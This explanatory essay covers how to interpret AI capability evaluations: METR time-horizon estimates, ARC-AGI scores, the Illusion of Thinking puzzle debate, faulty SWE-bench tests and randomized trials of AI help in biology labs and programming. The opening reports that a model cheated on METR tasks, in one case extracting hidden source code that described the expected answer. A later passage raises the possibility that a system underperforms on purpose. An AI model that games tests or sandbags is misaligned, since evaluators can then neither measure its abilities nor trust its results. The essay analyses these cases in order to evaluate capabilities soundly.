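In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the *Time Horizon 1.1* suite. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Longer tasks alone would not have solved this problem. In its report of 26 June, METR (2026) gave three estimates of the 50 per cent horizon. The last column shows the doubling time that each would imply since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

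| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 139 days |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 79 days |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given | less than about 60 days |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That rule makes sense if we want to know how often the model completes a task as intended, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it did not cheat. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

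The choice between the two estimates matters more here than the choice of trend line. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling time of 207 days predicts about 5 hours by the date of the report, 131 days predicts 13 hours, and 89 days predicts 44 hours. The first estimate fits the 131-day hypothesis well and narrowly excludes the 89-day one. The second excludes the 207-day hypothesis and is compatible with the 89-day one. Someone could defend either the 131-day or the 89-day hypothesis by choosing how to score the cheating.

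METR still had to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This is reasonable when the direct measurement is so uncertain. But because METR assumed that the trend was a useful guide, we can't use its conclusion as evidence that the trend has continued.

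## Claims about what AI systems can and cannot do

A single success refutes the claim that no AI system can do a task, just as one non-black raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. The Olympiad medals of 2025, for example, refuted the claim that no language model could win gold. A failed test does not refute the claim that a system can do a task, because nobody can try every way of running the system. The failure makes the claim less probable, but only slightly if the test would often miss an ability that the system has.

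### How much a failed test shows

Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has some ability. If it does, our test reveals the ability 70 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the system always fails. A pass would therefore settle the matter. After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.23

The failure lowers the probability that the system can do the task from 50 to 23 per cent.

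How much evidence further failures add depends on why the test misses the ability. If the misses are independent, a system with the ability fails two tests with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. But the misses may share a cause, such as unclear instructions or a time limit that is too short. In the third column of the table, such a fault hides the ability in 20 per cent of cases, however often we repeat the test. In the other 80 per cent, each test has a separate 12.5 per cent chance of missing it, so the chance that any one test misses the ability is still 30 per cent.

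| Failed tests in a row | Misses are independent | Most misses share a cause | All misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 17% | 23% |

In the third column, the probability never falls below 16.7 per cent. We would learn more by rewriting the instructions or allowing more time than by repeating the same test. A system may also underperform deliberately, which could cause it to fail repeated tests even with clearer instructions.

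The word "can" is also ambiguous. In 2025 a user of an online forum reported that OpenAI's o4-mini could not play hangman. In one game the model replied that its word contained no B, then gave the word as "butterfly". In another it replied that "schmaltziness" contained no vowels. A second user played hangman with o4-mini without problems, but got it to fail by asking for a harder word and a vaguer clue.

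The second user's successful games settle the question if "can" means "has done it at least once", but not if it means "succeeds at least nine times in ten", because a much less reliable player would also win some games. A player that reliable would lose two games out of two at most 1 per cent of the time if the games were independent, but these may not have been, because the first user had asked for a hint in both. A single success or failure can't settle a claim about reliability, which requires enough varied trials to estimate a success rate.

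### o3 and ARC-AGI-2

In April 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting. Each puzzle in the benchmark gives a few examples of one grid of coloured squares changing into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Ordinary people averaged 60 per cent, and for every task at least two people had found the answer within two attempts. At its high setting, o3 timed out or gave no response on most tasks, so the foundation left those results off its leaderboard.

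One forum writer called the score clear evidence that the best AI models had general intelligence far below human level, and used it to argue that general AI would not arrive within five years. The writer said models had become only somewhat better in the previous two years and would probably become only somewhat better in the next two. In 2026 the best systems scored above 90 per cent.

The new scores refute the claim that AI systems cannot solve these puzzles, and they count heavily against the forecast of slow progress, at least on this benchmark. They do not change o3's 2025 score or refute the wider claim that general AI will not arrive by 2030. The writer had said in advance that even a perfect score would not show general intelligence, so this is not an after-the-fact excuse.

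This position relies on the idea that failing to clear a low bar is stronger evidence than clearing it. A system that is bad at chess lacks human-level general intelligence, but Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, was superb at chess and could do nothing else. Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose a generally intelligent system would clear some bar with probability 0.99 and any other system with probability 0.7. From even odds, a failure lowers the probability of general intelligence to 3 per cent, while a success raises it only to 59 per cent.

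The success is weak evidence because we assumed that most other systems would succeed too. If only 5 per cent of them did, a success would raise the probability to 95 per cent. Anyone who wants to dismiss a success in advance therefore has to argue that systems without general intelligence would often succeed. In April 2025 there was little experience to judge this by, since no leading model had come close to solving ARC-AGI-2.

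The arithmetic also applies only to the system that took the test. A general AI built in 2030 would have to pass the test, but its predecessors could still fail it in 2025. To get a forecast from o3's score, the writer also had to assume that progress would be slow, and that assumption turned out to be wrong for this benchmark.

The high scores should therefore have some effect on the wider claim. Suppose someone gave general AI by 2030 a probability of 10 per cent. They thought a score above 90 per cent by the end of 2026 had a probability of 0.8 if general AI was coming by 2030, and 0.3 if it wasn't. The high score raises their probability of general AI by 2030 from 10 per cent to 23 per cent. If scores had stayed low until the end of 2026, that probability would have fallen to 3 per cent. Someone who would have lowered their probability after continued failure can't consistently ignore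 the success.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a more careful "cannot" claim in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

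All the models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size they also began to write less before answering, although they were well under their output limit. Giving them the solution method and asking them only to carry it out did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

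Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus. The most damaging objection was that some puzzles had no solution. The River Crossing puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the models received a zero for failing to solve it.

Lawsen also pointed to limits on answer length. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each Hanoi move takes about ten. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the full solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen argued that models sometimes choose to stop early, and cited one that wrote it was stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the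 programs were correct, but ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also showed that models usually made errors long before running out of space; with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that stops early to save space gives an incomplete answer rather than an illegal move, so this is good evidence against the main reply about length.

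Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to rule out length as the cause, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed. The number of people was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the original result for large groups came from puzzles that had no solution.

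### What a sudden collapse shows

Even a genuine collapse is hard to interpret. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again reported abrupt falls in accuracy, often of more than 50 per cent. They had predicted that models that follow an algorithm would get worse gradually, while models that match patterns would collapse, so they took the collapse as evidence of pattern matching.

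Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this inference. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves a puzzle of L moves with probability p^L. The table shows the result for a model that follows the right method but makes occasional slips.

| Disks | Moves | Solved, at 99.5% accuracy per move | Solved, at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 97% |
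| 7 | 127 | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about one in a billion | 1.7% |

Accuracy falls steeply even though the model's method never changes, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Such a collapse is about equally probable under either explanation, so it does little to distinguish them. Utsho and colleagues also define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but even a gently declining curve has such a point.

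Apple's data contain better evidence that occasional slips don't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If it had slipped at a constant rate, its first error would have come at about the same point in both puzzles.

The claim that "every model collapses beyond some size" is also almost impossible to refute. A new model that solves a 12-disk puzzle may still collapse at 15 disks. Any system with limited memory or a limited answer length must fail at some size, including a person working with a pencil. The claim becomes testable only if its supporters name a size and say what help the model may use.

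Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked language models to reconstruct a random logical formula one term at a time. At each step the model received the terms already found and new data, which together were enough to work out the next term. Because the formulas were random, the models had almost certainly not seen them in training. As the number of earlier terms grew, accuracy on the next term collapsed in both small and large models, though sooner in the small ones. The models avoided this collapse when they could write and run code.

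The Apple result has therefore held up for language models that carry out long, exact procedures without tools, but it does not extend to AI systems that can run programs. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, comparing the test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. Excluding tools is reasonable for studying a model's unaided reasoning, and a correct Hanoi program proves little about reasoning, since models have probably seen many such programs. But someone who wants to know whether an AI system can do a job should test it with the tools it would have in that job.

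### Passes also depend on the test

We assumed earlier that a system without the ability never passes our test. If such a system passed 5 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the probability that the system has the ability from 50 to 93 per cent instead of 100. Before we treat a success as refuting "no system can", we have to rule out leaked answers, hidden human help and the kind of cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. We also have to say which system succeeded.

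ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard test software, which treats all companies' models alike. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game.

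Both figures can be right. The higher one refutes the claim that no AI system can solve these games, if "system" includes the software around the model. The lower one is fairer for comparing Astra with models from other companies. But a score of 62.7 per cent does not show that Astra lacked the ability to solve the rest, since changing the software was enough to bring out that ability. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was a general AI.

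The scoring can also be wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real software faults, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by asking programmers to screen out unfair problems from a larger benchmark. The set has 500 problems, and in February 2026 OpenAI reported a new audit of 138 that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a programmer who solved all 500 correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score only about 84 per cent.

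OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a pass on one of those may show only that the model remembers the answer. A failure on one of the 82 problems is no evidence that a model cannot program, because the tests are faulty. Since faulty tests lower scores and familiar problems raise them, adding back the missing points would not be enough to correct a score. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

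### AI help for novices in the laboratory

A single success can't show that AI helps people do something, because the same person might have succeeded without it, so researchers need a comparison group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that represented stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

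| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, observed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, observed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| All three core tasks, Bayesian model | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical single task, Bayesian model | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The difference in the first row was not significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.76. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

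The researchers fitted the Bayesian model afterwards to learn more from the data. It combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences between tasks and between people. Its estimate for a typical task is 1.42, with an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. This is compatible with the first row because the outcomes differ. AI could help people with individual steps without many more of them completing three difficult tasks in eight weeks. The participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They struggled with the task that required choosing DNA fragments, for which the models often gave wrong sequences.

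The intervals for the two outcomes also overlap almost completely, and both include no effect and a doubling of success. By our calculation, the nine completions favour no effect over a 1.4-fold improvement by only about 1.4 to 1, and over a doubling by about 2.5 to 1. The trial, including its estimate of 1.42, therefore doesn't prove either that AI helps novices or that it doesn't. The Bayesian estimate also calls for some extra caution because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

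The trial gives much stronger evidence against the forecasts. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish. If the true rate had been 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. But the internet group also did worse than expected, so the forecasters may have misjudged how hard the tasks were rather than how much AI helps. The ratio of their two forecasts, 2.25, lies inside the interval in the first row.

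The result also doesn't show what later models would do, or what people with more practice using them could achieve. The participants had only four hours of training with language models, and 40 per cent of those in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the task harder. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

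### AI tools and experienced programmers

The first of METR's trials of programmers produced a statistically significant result that surprised almost everyone. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI for each one.

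| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The 95 per cent interval for the measured effect runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time with AI. On a logarithmic scale, no effect is about 2.2 standard errors from the result, and the developers' forecast is more than five. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, and very strong evidence that it did not speed them up by as much as they expected. It also shows that programmers' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement, since these developers still believed afterwards that AI had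 saved them time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. Many were specific to this setting, in which experts worked on large projects they knew well and had to meet high standards. The trial therefore does not refute the claims that AI speeds up other programmers or that later tools would speed up these experts.

METR (2025) worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were not generally capable or useful. In its own recent tests, AI systems had completed tasks that take people one to two hours. One participant in an online discussion did treat the slowdown as failure on an easy test, and as strong evidence that AI was not approaching human-level ability. Like the argument about o3, this one lacks an assumption about progress, without which a failure by the tools of early 2025 is weak evidence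 about the tools of 2030.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer AI tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on the time taken.

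METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

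Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 2 hours in 10, or 20 per cent. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the trial measures a saving of only half an hour in 7 hours, or 7 per cent.

METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this partly on conversations with developers and calls its trial data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR expects selection bias to grow as the tools improve, because the developers who benefit most will be the least willing to work without them.
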